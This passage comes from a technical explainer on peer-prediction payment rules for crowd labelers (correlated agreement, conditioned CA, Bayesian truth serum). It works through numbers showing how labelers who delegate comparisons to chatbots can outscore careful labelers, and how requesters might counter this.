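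In the earlier example, the reward model scored the couplets 1.2, the looser poem 0.4 and the third poem 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the third poem has a 60% chance of beating the looser poem and a 40% chance of beating the couplets. A labeler therefore earns 0.39 on average for choosing the couplets and loses 0.39 on average for choosing the looser poem.

The rule depends on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If people prefer $a$ to $b$ more than half the time, and $b$ to $c$ more than half the time, the probability that they prefer $a$ to $c$ must be higher than either of those probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, so a requester who trains a standard reward model has in effect already accepted it. The proof also assumes that labelers' opinions come from one population with the same tastes. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, and no other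 equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Chen and colleagues also tested the rule on two real datasets, one of them on preferences among kinds of sushi. The data did not fit the assumptions perfectly, but labelers still had a stronger incentive to report honestly.

In some projects, labelers rank several responses instead of comparing two. For these projects, *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to plain agreement. It proposes paying labelers for each pair of items they put in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Paying for agreement is normally a poor incentive because labelers with a minority opinion earn more by hiding it. But if all items are equally likely to be good before anyone evaluates them, and labelers order any two correctly more often than not, a labeler who prefers one item should expect a peer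 to prefer it too. The guarantee of honesty holds for risk-averse labelers and for labelers of differing skill.

The 2026 rule also addresses a gap in earlier rules, which generally assume that labelers report everything they perceive. Someone comparing two responses usually has a sense of how much better one is, but a two-way choice doesn't record it. The 2026 rule's drawback is that it needs several people to judge the same pair, while the 2024 rule can work with sparse comparisons.

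### When peers share a chatbot

These proofs compare honest labelers with people who ignore the tasks or distort what they saw. Delegating to a chatbot fits neither case, because the chatbot's answer depends on the task and the labeler may not have formed an opinion to distort.

In the constructed example, a delegate and a careful labeler agree on 62% of shared tasks, for a CA score of 0.12. Two delegates agree on all of them and score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, the highest score possible with two answers. Suppose a share $d$ of a labeler's possible peers delegate. The average scores are

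$$\text{careful labeler: } 0.18(1-d) + 0.12d$$

$$\text{delegate: } 0.12(1-d) + 0.50d$$

Delegating pays more once $0.38d$ exceeds $0.06(1-d)$, that is, once $d$ exceeds 0.06/0.44, or about 14%.

| Share of peers who delegate | Careful labeler's score | Delegate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The 14% is a tipping point. When a smaller share of labelers delegate, those who do and care only about the score should go back to reading. Above 14%, each new delegate makes delegation more attractive to the others, until everyone delegates and earns nearly three times what they would have earned if all had labeled carefully. Xu and Malkin's estimates for survey respondents fall on both sides of 14%, at 8% on Prolific and 84% on MTurk.

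The threshold so far ignores the cost of effort, which lowers it. Among careful peers, reading earns 0.18 points more than clicking blindly but only 0.06 more than using a chatbot. To cover the same 17 cents of effort, a point now has to be worth $2.78 instead of 93 cents, and a careful labeler would earn an average of 50 cents per comparison. Even then, a single delegate among the peers would make delegating the better choice. At $5 a point, the threshold is 6% and the average payment is 90 cents, nine times the piece rate of 10 cents used earlier.

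The threshold also depends on how often the chatbots agree. If delegates used different chatbots that agreed on only 80% of tasks, it would be 25%. If the chatbots' errors were independent, a delegate paired with another delegate would score just 0.08, and delegating would never earn more than careful work, though it would still save effort. A more accurate chatbot makes delegating more attractive. One that was right 85% of the time instead of 70% would earn a delegate 0.21 against a careful peer, compared with 0.18 for careful work, so delegating would earn more even if nobody else did it.

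DMI's stronger guarantee doesn't help here, and DMI does worse than CA. Its average payment is proportional to the square of a determinant. The determinant is 0.09 for two careful labelers, 0.06 for a careful labeler and a delegate, and 0.25 for two delegates. Squaring widens the gap in the delegates' favor and lowers the threshold to about 7%.

The rules for comparisons and rankings have the same weakness. Under the *Carrot and Stick* rule, delegates who copy one consistent ranking earn 0.67 on average, while careful labelers who match a true ranking on 80% of comparisons earn 0.24. The ratio between these payments is the same as under CA. Chen and colleagues show that, for honest labelers, the payment amounts to a test of whether the three answers are consistent with one another. A model that ranks consistently passes this test every time. Under the 2026 rule for rankings, delegates who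 submit the same ranking collect the full payment.

### The cheap-signal objection and its answers

Gao and colleagues raised the general form of this problem in 2016, before chatbots could do such work. Their main example was students grading one another's essays. Any student can see an essay's length or count its spelling mistakes with almost no effort. If they all grade by length, their grades will agree closely on each essay and vary from essay to essay, as careful grades would.

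The proof applies to any payment rule that works without advance knowledge of how careful answers correlate. If labelers can also see an effortless signal with the same statistical pattern as careful answers, the requester must pay the same for both, because it sees only the answers. Honesty may still be an equilibrium, but there is another in which all labelers report the effortless signal, and every labeler prefers it because they earn the same pay without the effort.

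The theorem shows only that such situations exist for every rule, not that peer prediction fails everywhere. A popular chatbot is a bad case, however. For simplicity, Gao and colleagues assumed a low-effort signal unrelated to quality. Under CA, a student who was the only one grading by such a signal would earn nothing, whereas a lone delegate in the constructed example keeps two-thirds of a careful labeler's score. Labelers can therefore shift from careful work to delegation much more easily.

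Shnayder and colleagues answered the objection in their own paper. They called the problem "seemingly pervasive" but wrote that it does no harm if careful answers earn a higher CA score than labelers could get from any other signal. Some low-effort signals score too low to cause trouble because they vary too little. If everyone followed a shortcut that gave the answer A on nine tasks out of ten, they would agree across different tasks 82% of the time and score 0.18, no more than careful labelers. But if everyone used the same chatbot and it gave each answer half the time, they would score the maximum of 0.50. Careful labelers would score lower because they sometimes disagree about poems.

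Dasgupta and Ghosh relied partly on secrecy to prevent collusion, since labelers in their model don't know whom the requester will compare them with. But two strangers who consult the same chatbot coordinate without knowing of each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh also proved that if each task has any nonzero chance of going to a trusted labeler who answers honestly and better than chance, honest effort by everyone becomes essentially the only equilibrium. That result depends on their model's assumption that a labeler who makes no effort can do no better than toss a coin. With the chatbot from the constructed example, a small chance is not enough, and about 86% of peers would have to be careful.

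Peer prediction removes the reward for blind clicking, and it can sustain careful work in a group where few people delegate and the pay covers the effort. But it can't get a group to stop delegating once delegation to one model is widespread. Gao and colleagues concluded that requesters should drop the peer comparison and instead compare some answers with those of trusted evaluators. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* keeps the peer comparison but makes it conditional on the answers of a model that the requester runs.

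## Scoring only what a model does not already supply

A requester, like a labeler, can have a language model answer every task. The requester can then work out how much of the agreement between labelers the model's answers explain, and pay only for the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule based on this idea, *conditioned CA*, in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. It applies correlated agreement separately within each group of tasks to which the requester's model gave the same answer.

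Labelers who copy that model earn nothing. On tasks where the model chose A, they all answer A, so their answers match as often across different tasks as on the same task. Careful labelers sometimes disagree with the model, and they earn money because they tend to disagree with it on the same tasks.

### Paying for the part that takes effort

The idea predates chatbots, and Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, asked how to pay people when their quick answers are biased in the same direction. In one of their examples, people are asked which US state is closest to Africa. Most guess Florida, while anyone who looks it up answers Maine. If pay depends on agreement with others, an expert earns more by answering Florida.

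The expert also knows what other people will guess. Kong and Schoenebeck assume more generally that whoever works harder also knows the quick answer. They let people report both answers and pay for each level of effort separately. Pay at each level depends on how much a person's report reveals about a peer's answer beyond what the peer's quicker answers do.

They measure this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about another. In their essay-grading example, a grader can note an essay's length, judge the writing, or read for quality. Writing and quality are both good or both bad in 80% of essays. A grader who stops at the writing shares 0.919 units of information with a thorough peer, nearly 99% of the 0.931 that another thorough grader would share, so few people would bother to read for quality. But if the requester counts only information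 about the peer's quality judgment that length and writing don't supply, the grader who stops at the writing has 0.0041 units and the thorough grader has 0.0115, nearly three times as much.

Rewarding such small remainders is expensive. The cheapest scheme in the example gets two of ten graders to read for quality and pays over 700 times as much for a unit of information about quality as for a unit about writing. At that rate, small chance differences in measured information would cause large swings in pay.

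Kong and Schoenebeck suggested that machine learning could supply the quick answers, but they didn't test their rules on real people. Zhang and colleagues have the requester generate the quick answers with a language model. They also drop the assumption that a careful labeler knows the quick answer. This suits preference labels, because someone who compares two poems without using a chatbot can't be sure which one a chatbot would choose.

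### Conditioned CA, line by line

The requester starts with a table of the labelers' answers and one answer per task from its own model. It then takes six steps.

1. For each model answer $k$, it works out which pairs of answers count as agreement. It takes the share of tasks on which one labeler answered $h$ and another $l$, and subtracts the share that chance would produce:

$$\Delta_{h,l,k}=\Pr(h,l\mid k)-\Pr(h\mid k)\,\Pr(l\mid k)$$

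If the result is positive, $h$ and $l$ count as agreeing in that group. When there are only two possible answers, the requester can normally skip this step and count identical answers.

2. It groups the tasks by the model's answer and notes each group's share of the total.
3. For each task that a labeler did in a group, it picks a random peer who did the same task, and adds a point if their answers agree.
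4. It picks a random task from the same group that the peer also did, and deducts a point if the peer's answer there agrees with the labeler's answer to the original task.
5. It averages these points over the labeler's tasks in the group and multiplies the average by the group's share.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other groups and adds up the results.

Suppose the model prefers response A, the couplets, while a labeler and a peer both prefer response B, the looser poem. The labeler gains a point. The requester then looks at another task on which the model chose A. If the peer also chose A there, the labeler keeps the point. If the labeler and the peer had both chosen A on the first task, the requester would have deducted the point.

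A labeler's peer can change from task to task, so no two labelers need to share a whole batch of tasks. But the requester must then treat all labelers as interchangeable when estimating which answers tend to occur together.

### The constructed example with the model taken out

In the constructed example, the model chooses A on 500 of 1,000 tasks and is right on 350 of those. Two careful labelers both answer A on 230 of the 500 and both answer B on 110, so they agree on 68%. Each answers A on 62% of the group, so their answers to different tasks match with probability $0.62^2+0.38^2=0.529$. Their score is

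$$0.680-0.529=0.151$$

and it is the same where the model chose B. Under unconditioned CA they scored 0.18. A delegate who uses the requester's exact model scores 0 with any peer.

When all peers are careful, reading instead of copying now earns an extra 0.151 points, up from 0.06. A point therefore has to be worth $1.10 to cover 17 cents of effort, down from $2.78, and the average payment falls from 50 cents to 17. Peers who delegate still make careful work less profitable, because agreeing with them earns nothing. If half the peers delegate, a point has to be worth $2.20. If they all do, a careful labeler also earns nothing and has no reason to read.

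The requester probably won't have exactly the same answers that the delegates received. Suppose the requester's model matches theirs on 90% of tasks, and the mismatches are unrelated to which response is right. On tasks where the requester's model outputs A, the delegates' model outputs A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Two delegates agree on every shared task, and their answers to different tasks match 82% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. Two careful labelers score 0.162. Delegates can therefore outscore careful labelers by sharing a few answers that the requester's model doesn't reproduce.

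The table shows how quickly the protection weakens. The last column gives the share of peers who must delegate before a labeler earns more by delegating than by working carefully.

| Match between the two models | Two careful labelers | Careful labeler and delegate | Two delegates | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.151 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 95% | 0.157 | 0.023 | 0.095 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.180 | 46% |
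| 80% | 0.170 | 0.077 | 0.320 | 28% |
| 50% (chance) | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.500 | 14% |

The bottom row is unconditioned CA. Even a match of 80% doubles the tipping point, but only an exact match removes it.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove a broad guarantee under strong assumptions and a narrower one that assumes less. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_i$ labeler $i$'s careful answer, $Z_i$ the answer labeler $i$ could get from a chatbot, and $Z$ the answer from the requester's model. $P_c$ denotes probabilities among tasks where $Z=c$, and $P_{b,c}$ denotes probabilities among tasks where $Z=c$ and $Y=b$.

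The broad guarantee covers every strategy a labeler could follow, and it needs two conditions. Once the requester knows its own model's answer, the labeler's chatbot must reveal almost nothing more about the right answer:

$$\left|P_c(Z_i=a,\,Y=b)-P_c(Z_i=a)\,P_c(Y=b)\right|\le\varepsilon_i$$

And once the right answer is known too, one labeler's chatbot must reveal almost nothing about another's:

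$$\left|P_{b,c}(Z_i=a,\,Z_j=d)-P_{b,c}(Z_i=a)\,P_{b,c}(Z_j=d)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

If both hold for all answers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, no strategy can beat universal honesty by more than

$$(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j)\,n^2+(\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j)\,n^3$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers. This margin grows fast. If all three errors are 0.01, it is 0.28 for a two-way choice, more than the 0.151 that careful labelers earn in the example. For a six-point scale it is 5.4, although no score can exceed 1. The theorem therefore says something useful only when the requester's model reproduces the labelers' chatbots almost perfectly.

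The narrower guarantee covers what Zhang and colleagues call *naive strategies*. On each task, the labeler either works and reports honestly or submits something that ignores their own judgment, such as a random choice or a chatbot's answer. It needs only one condition:

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)>\max\{I(Z_i;Z_j\mid Z),\ I(Z_i;X_j\mid Z)\}$$

Here $I$ is a form of mutual information equal to twice the average conditioned CA score. The condition is that two careful labelers must outscore both two who delegate and a mixed pair. In the constructed example, this holds when the models match on more than about 91% of tasks. Labelers then earn the most when all of them are careful, but everyone delegating can still be an equilibrium. At a 95% match, a labeler whose peers nearly all delegate earns more by delegating too.

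On longer scales, the requester learns from the labels which answers count as agreement, so if many labelers delegate, it may learn a pattern that favors them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a pattern can't pay more than honest work, but their proof requires the two strong conditions to hold exactly.

### Reading first, then asking the chatbot

The narrower guarantee does not cover a labeler who forms a judgment and then mixes it with a chatbot's answer. Suppose that among tasks on which the requester's model outputs B, the right answer is A 10% of the time, and careful labelers always spot these cases. Suppose also that the labelers' chatbot outputs A on 5% of these tasks, independently of the right answer. Two honest labelers score 0.18, two who copy the chatbot score 0.095, and a pair with one of each scores 0, so the weaker condition holds comfortably.

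Suppose both labelers answer A whenever either their own judgment or the chatbot's answer is A. They both answer A on the same 14.5% of tasks and score 0.248. This is more than honest labelers score, because the chatbot gives them extra shared answers that the requester's model doesn't explain. Nearly a third of their As are wrong. A labeler who blends the two answers this way while their peer is honest scores 0.171, slightly less than by being honest, but once others blend, blending scores higher than honesty.

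Zhang and colleagues use a similar blending strategy to prove that the broad guarantee requires the strong conditions. The numbers in their proof violate their own assumption that a careful answer and a chatbot's answer are independent given the truth, but the simpler case above satisfies that assumption and leads to the same conclusion.

They consider such strategies complicated and unrealistic, closer to malice than to laziness. That is probably true of a labeler who calculates which mixture pays best. But labelers also blend when they consult a chatbot on close calls, which is an ordinary way to use one. Whether this raises their pay depends on how their own judgments overlap with the chatbot's, so a requester can't assume that conditioned CA discourages it.

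### Tests on real labels

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two collections of human labels. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers judged each comment, and each worker judged 73 on average. In the other, people recruited on Prolific compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Two ordinary labelers and two experts labeled each of the 10,461 pairs, and each labeler judged about 180 on average.

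The researchers had five language models answer every task three times. They used one answer as the requester's and the other two as the answers of two delegates. The strong conditions failed even when all three answers came from the same model, because the delegates' answers were still correlated after accounting for the requester's. A likely reason is that a model heavily favors one response on some tasks and splits almost evenly between responses on others. The requester's single answer doesn't show how strongly the model favors a response, but the strength of that preference affects both delegates' answers.

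The weaker condition fared better. When the requester and the delegates used the same model, two people outscored a person paired with a delegate in every dataset, and they outscored two delegates in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and label type. The margins were small on the preference data. The table gives average conditioned CA scores, calculated by halving the paper's mutual information figures.

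| Model used by requester and delegates | Two people | Two delegates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.133 | 0.113 |
| GPT-4 | 0.113 | 0.128 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.143 | 0.118 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.142 | 0.124 |

The method failed only with GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Before conditioning, a GPT-4 label had more in common with a person's preference label than two experts' labels had with each other. Unconditioned CA would therefore have paid a lone GPT-4 delegate more than an honest expert. Conditioning reversed that ranking, but two GPT-4 delegates paired together still scored higher than two people.

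### Can the scores pick out delegates?

No dataset records which labelers delegated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated bad labelers. They replaced up to 20% of the labelers with copies of a model, up to 20% with random answers, and up to 20% with labelers who gave the most common label nine times out of ten. They treated everyone else as careful. They then compared methods by *AUC*, the probability that a method ranks a random replacement as more suspect than a random original labeler, which is 0.5 for guessing.

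The next table shows the average AUC when the delegates used GPT-4. In one trial out of ten, the AUC was no higher than the figure in brackets. "Agreement against the model" counts only shared answers that differ from those of the requester's model. Dawid–Skene is a statistical model that estimates each labeler's error rates from the labels.

| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
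| Simple agreement | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| CA | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.70 (0.43) |
| Agreement against the model | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.70 (0.45) |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.41) |
| Conditioned CA | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Conditioned CA's lead is small on the comments and large on the preference labels. In the worst tenth of preference trials, the other four methods fell below 0.5, meaning they ranked the original labelers as more suspect than the replacements. GPT-4's labels agree well with people's and with one another, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of quality tends to rate copies of them highly.

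The large lead on preference labels depends on GPT-4, though. With the other four models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better.

| Delegates' model (preference labels) | CA | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The weaker models probably disagreed with people often enough to look like outliers. Labelers now have chatbots much stronger than GPT-4, so of the five rows, the GPT-4 row is the best guide to present conditions. Conditioned CA is also the most consistent method. Across all 20 combinations of model and label type, its lowest average was 0.78, while each of the other methods fell to 0.68 or below at least once.

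Conditioned CA gained most with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was the only model that failed the weaker condition on preference data. At most a fifth of the labelers in these trials copied GPT-4, so a delegate's peers were mostly people, and a delegate paired with a person scored lower than two people did. If most labelers copied GPT-4, the ranking could reverse.

The test is easier than real life because each simulated delegate copied one model on every task. None consulted a chatbot only on hard comparisons or blended its answer with their own. Some of the "careful" labelers' answers may also come from models, since the preference dataset appeared in October 2024, when workers on Prolific already had chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that some of these original labelers scored below the average delegate, and suggest hidden cheating or unusually difficult tasks as reasons. Because difficult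 tasks could explain a low score, it is weak grounds for dismissing a labeler.

It would be weaker still in an ordinary labeling contract. In the constructed example, chance typically moves the score of a labeler with 180 tasks by about 0.05, well below the 0.151 gap between careful labelers and delegates. With 25 tasks, about the average for NVIDIA's labelers, chance moves it by 0.13. However, the requester can run the model on fewer tasks. In most of the tests, half of the tasks were enough to beat unconditioned CA.

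### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these tests with newer models. The nearest recent evidence is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which found that 13 language models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that also divided people. If the same texts divide both groups, some of the human agreement rewarded by conditioned CA may reflect only how clear a text is, information that a second answer from the model would also carry.

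Careful labelers also score lower as models improve. If the model in the constructed example were right on 90% of tasks instead of 70%, two careful labelers would score 0.065 instead of 0.151, and at 95% they would score 0.034. The requester would have to pay more for each point, and chance would account for more of each labeler's pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that pay based on accuracy similarly stops motivating human effort as AI accuracy improves, and proposes audits instead.

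Zhang and colleagues add that their method suits tasks on which human judgment is the standard. If models become much better than people at a task, agreement among people that the model doesn't explain may consist largely of shared human mistakes, which the rule would reward. This is less of a worry for questions of taste, such as which goldfish poem is more enjoyable, than for questions of fact.

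### When the requester doesn't know which model

Conditioning on the wrong model can be worse than not conditioning at all. Suppose the requester in the constructed example uses a second model that is also right 70% of the time but whose errors are independent of those of the delegates' model. Two careful labelers then score 0.151, a mixed pair 0.101 and two delegates 0.487. Delegating has a higher expected score than careful labeling once about 12% of peers delegate, compared with 14% under unconditioned CA.

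Zhang and colleagues suggest that the requester run several candidate models, compute each labeler's score with each one, and keep the lowest. A careful labeler should score reasonably well whichever model the requester uses, while a labeler who delegates should score badly with at least one. The method remained the most reliable of those compared in a test where delegating labelers chose at random between two models and the requester had both. They did not report a test in which labelers used a model missing from the requester's list. A long list can also penalize careful labelers, because the lowest of many noisy scores will sometimes be low by chance.

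They consider the problem less serious if every delegate uses a different model, since the answers would then be less alike and older methods could flag them as outliers. But different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large set of benchmark results. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

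Labelers who delegate to different chatbots may therefore still raise one another's scores. But for the same reason, a requester who uses a different chatbot from theirs may still account for much of what their answers have in common. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how often models share preferences between two acceptable responses.

Labelers can also coordinate on other easy signals that the requester's model does not capture. If they all pick the longer response, and length is unrelated to the model's choice, they can earn more than careful labelers however good the model is. The requester can measure length and condition on it as well, but only after thinking to do so. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledged this limit in 2018, with the example of people who coordinate on the third letter of the third word.

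### Written feedback

Scoring a written review by the same principle is harder because two people almost never write the same sentence. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, let a language model measure how much two reviews have in common. It reads one review of a scientific paper and calculates how probable it finds another person's review of the same paper. The first reviewer's score is

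$$\log \Pr(\text{peer's review}\mid \text{own review},\ \text{abstract})$$

Including the abstract conditions the prediction on it, so a review that merely restates the abstract doesn't help the model predict the peer's review. Before scoring, another model rewrites both reviews in a standard form so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared insight. Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is then an approximate equilibrium if the language model's probabilities are close to the true ones.

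They tested the rule on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before chatbots could have written them. In each of 500 trials, they scored a human review against another human review, then replaced the first with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written from the paper and scored the replacement against the same second review. On average, human reviews scored highest and GPT-3.5's lowest. Adding the abstract raised the average gap between human and GPT-4 reviews from 2.9 points to 5.4 and made it vary less from trial to trial.

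Individual scores overlapped heavily. The gap for GPT-4 roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, so the human review beat GPT-4's in an estimated 64% of trials. Without the abstract, the estimate is about 56%. A payment rule can use the average difference over many reviews, but a requester couldn't judge a single review this way.

Short texts are probably harder to score. Lu and colleagues damaged Yelp restaurant reviews, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and in some tests the damaged version scored higher than the original almost half the time. They used the rule without a synopsis for these reviews, and suggest that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied. NVIDIA's labelers wrote reasons of only 10 to 50 words.

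An abstract also covers only part of what a chatbot can supply, because a delegate can upload the whole paper. Zhang and colleagues therefore condition on a complete model-written review. They have GPT-4 mark each review as positive, negative or silent on 19 topics, such as novelty and experiment design, then remove whatever pattern the review shares with the model-written one and compare what is left. In simulations with reviews from 2024, this separated delegates from the original reviewers better than a direct comparison did, although the original reviewers may also have used chatbots. The method is a heuristic and lacks the guarantees of conditioned CA. But it scores judgments and ignores wording, so a reviewer who only had a chatbot polish the prose should score only slightly lower.

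*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a similar score to language models themselves. It rewards a model's answer for making other models' answers easier to predict, and uses the rewards to evaluate and train models.

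## Asking labelers to predict other people's answers

Conditioned CA depends on the requester having much the same model as the delegates. The *Bayesian truth serum* (BTS) instead gets its extra information from the labelers themselves. Each labeler gives an answer and forecasts what share of the other labelers will give each possible answer. Dražen Prelec of MIT introduced the method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). BTS pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the labelers collectively forecast.

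### Why true opinions tend to be surprisingly common

People who hold an opinion usually give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Prelec argues that this tendency, which psychologists often treat as a bias, can be sound reasoning. A labeler who enjoys the looser goldfish poem has learned that at least one person enjoys it, which is evidence that others will too. Labelers who prefer the couplets lack that evidence and forecast less support for the looser poem. The average includes both groups' forecasts, so the labeler who likes the looser poem should expect it to understate that poem's support.

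BTS therefore doesn't require a labeler to side with the majority. Suppose 30% of labelers prefer the looser poem, but labelers predicted 20% on average. That preference is then surprisingly common, and the minority earns more for its answers than the majority.

Unlike the rules based on agreement across tasks, the method can score a single question, so labelers don't have to share a batch of tasks and the requester doesn't have to know how answers correlate. The question also doesn't need a right answer, so the method suits matters of taste.

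### The score

Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of labelers who gave answer $k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the average forecast of that share. The average is a geometric mean, the kind that averages logarithms. A labeler who answers $k$ and forecasts shares $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term, the *information score*, is positive if the answer was more common than forecast and negative if it was less common. The second, the *forecast score*, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. When the two terms are weighted equally, the labelers' scores add up to zero, so a requester would pay a flat fee and use the scores to move money between labelers.

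The constructed example from earlier sections shows why labelers expect a higher score for answering honestly. Careful labelers are right 80% of the time, so each expects 68% of the others to agree with them. On a task where A is right, 80% answer A and forecast 68% for it, and 20% answer B and forecast 32% for A. The geometric mean forecasts are 58% for A and 37% for B, which gives A an information score of +0.31 and B a score of −0.62. A labeler who prefers A is 80% sure that A is right, and so expects a score of 0.13 for answering A and −0.43 for answering B.

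In a large group, one labeler's answer barely changes the shares, so lying about the answer doesn't improve the labeler's forecast score. That score is highest on average when labelers state the shares they expect. If everyone else is honest, a labeler does best by being honest in both reports, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

### What the proof assumes

Labelers must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, called a *common prior*, but the requester does not need to know them. There must also be many labelers. A labeler's opinion has to affect their forecast, and labelers who give the same answer should have the same beliefs about everyone else.

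That last assumption is doubtful for preference labels. Two people may both choose A, one because B contains an obvious error and the other on a whim. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that when people's impressions are richer than the two possible answers, those close to the dividing line may have a reason to misreport. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), Prelec himself noted that the advantage of honesty shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons. It also shrinks when everyone already knows how common each opinion is, because a labeler's own opinion is then little evidence of anyone else's.

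### A version for three labelers

BTS assumes a large group, but NVIDIA collected only three to five labels per comparison. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 paper) shows that BTS can reward lying in a group of three. In its example, there is a 70% chance that 80% of people hold an opinion and a 30% chance that only 10% do. Someone who holds the opinion should expect 76% of others to hold it, while someone who doesn't should expect 34% of others to hold it.

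In a large group, a person with the opinion can expect an information score of 0.19 for reporting it and −0.24 for denying it. In a group of three, the full score averages −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying. Each comparison in the smaller group uses only one other person's answer. The formula adds one imaginary answer of each kind to avoid shares of zero, so the share can only be one third or two thirds. Even if the other person agrees, the 67% share is below the 76% that person forecast, so the formula treats the opinion as rarer than predicted.

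Witkowski and Parkes's *robust BTS* uses the same two reports but scores them differently. To score Ana's answer, the requester takes the forecast for A from a second labeler, Ben, and moves it up if Ana answered A or down if she answered B. The size of the move is the distance from Ben's forecast to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The requester then grades the adjusted forecast against a third labeler's answer.

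Suppose Ben prefers B and forecasts 34% for A, while Ana answers A. The adjusted forecast is 68%. The score is again one point minus the square of the forecast error, so if the third labeler, Cara, answers A, Ana earns 0.90 points for her answer. The requester grades Ana's own forecast against Cara's answer by the same rule.

Ana's honest answer always moves Ben's forecast toward what she would believe if she knew his opinion as well as her own. With this grading rule, the adjusted forecast closest to that belief scores highest on average. In Witkowski and Parkes's example, Ana expects a score of 0.79 if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she lies. The guarantee holds for any group of three or more, and no labeler can get a negative score. But the method still needs a common prior and works only for two-way choices, so it can't score NVIDIA's six-point scale directly. Mytsyk and colleagues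 cite a 2013 extension to more than two answers.

### Using forecasts to choose the answer

The same reports can help the requester decide which answer to accept. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose accepting the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one whose share of responses exceeds the average prediction of that share. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. "Yes" got a smaller share than people predicted on average, so the rule correctly chose "no."

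Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, the one study that used Mechanical Turk. In that study, the average forecast was between 40% and 60% on 81% of questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. People who find forecasting hard may enter 50%. If everyone does so, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer.

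That would also undermine BTS as a payment rule. When every forecast is 50%, the information score rewards the most common answer, so a labeler with an unusual opinion earns more by hiding it.

Requesters also have less reason to overrule the majority on matters of taste. The people who knew about Harrisburg had a fact that others lacked, but a minority that prefers the looser poem may just have different tastes. If the requester wants to know which poem most people prefer, majority vote is the right way to combine honest answers, though BTS could still give labelers a reason to answer honestly.

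### When a model supplies both reports

Labelers who delegate can get the forecast from the same chatbot as the answer. Suppose 60% of careful labelers prefer A and everyone forecasts 50%. A's information score is $\ln(0.60/0.50)=+0.18$, and B's is $\ln(0.40/0.50)=-0.22$. Now suppose 30% of labelers delegate to a model that always chooses B, and forecasts stay at 50%. A's share falls to $0.7\times 60\%=42\%$. A then scores −0.17 and B scores +0.15, so the labelers who delegate score higher than the careful labelers who prefer A.

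| Share who delegate | A's share | A's information score | B's information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.18 | −0.22 |
| 10% | 54% | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| 17% (one in six) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 42% | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 30% | −0.51 | +0.34 |

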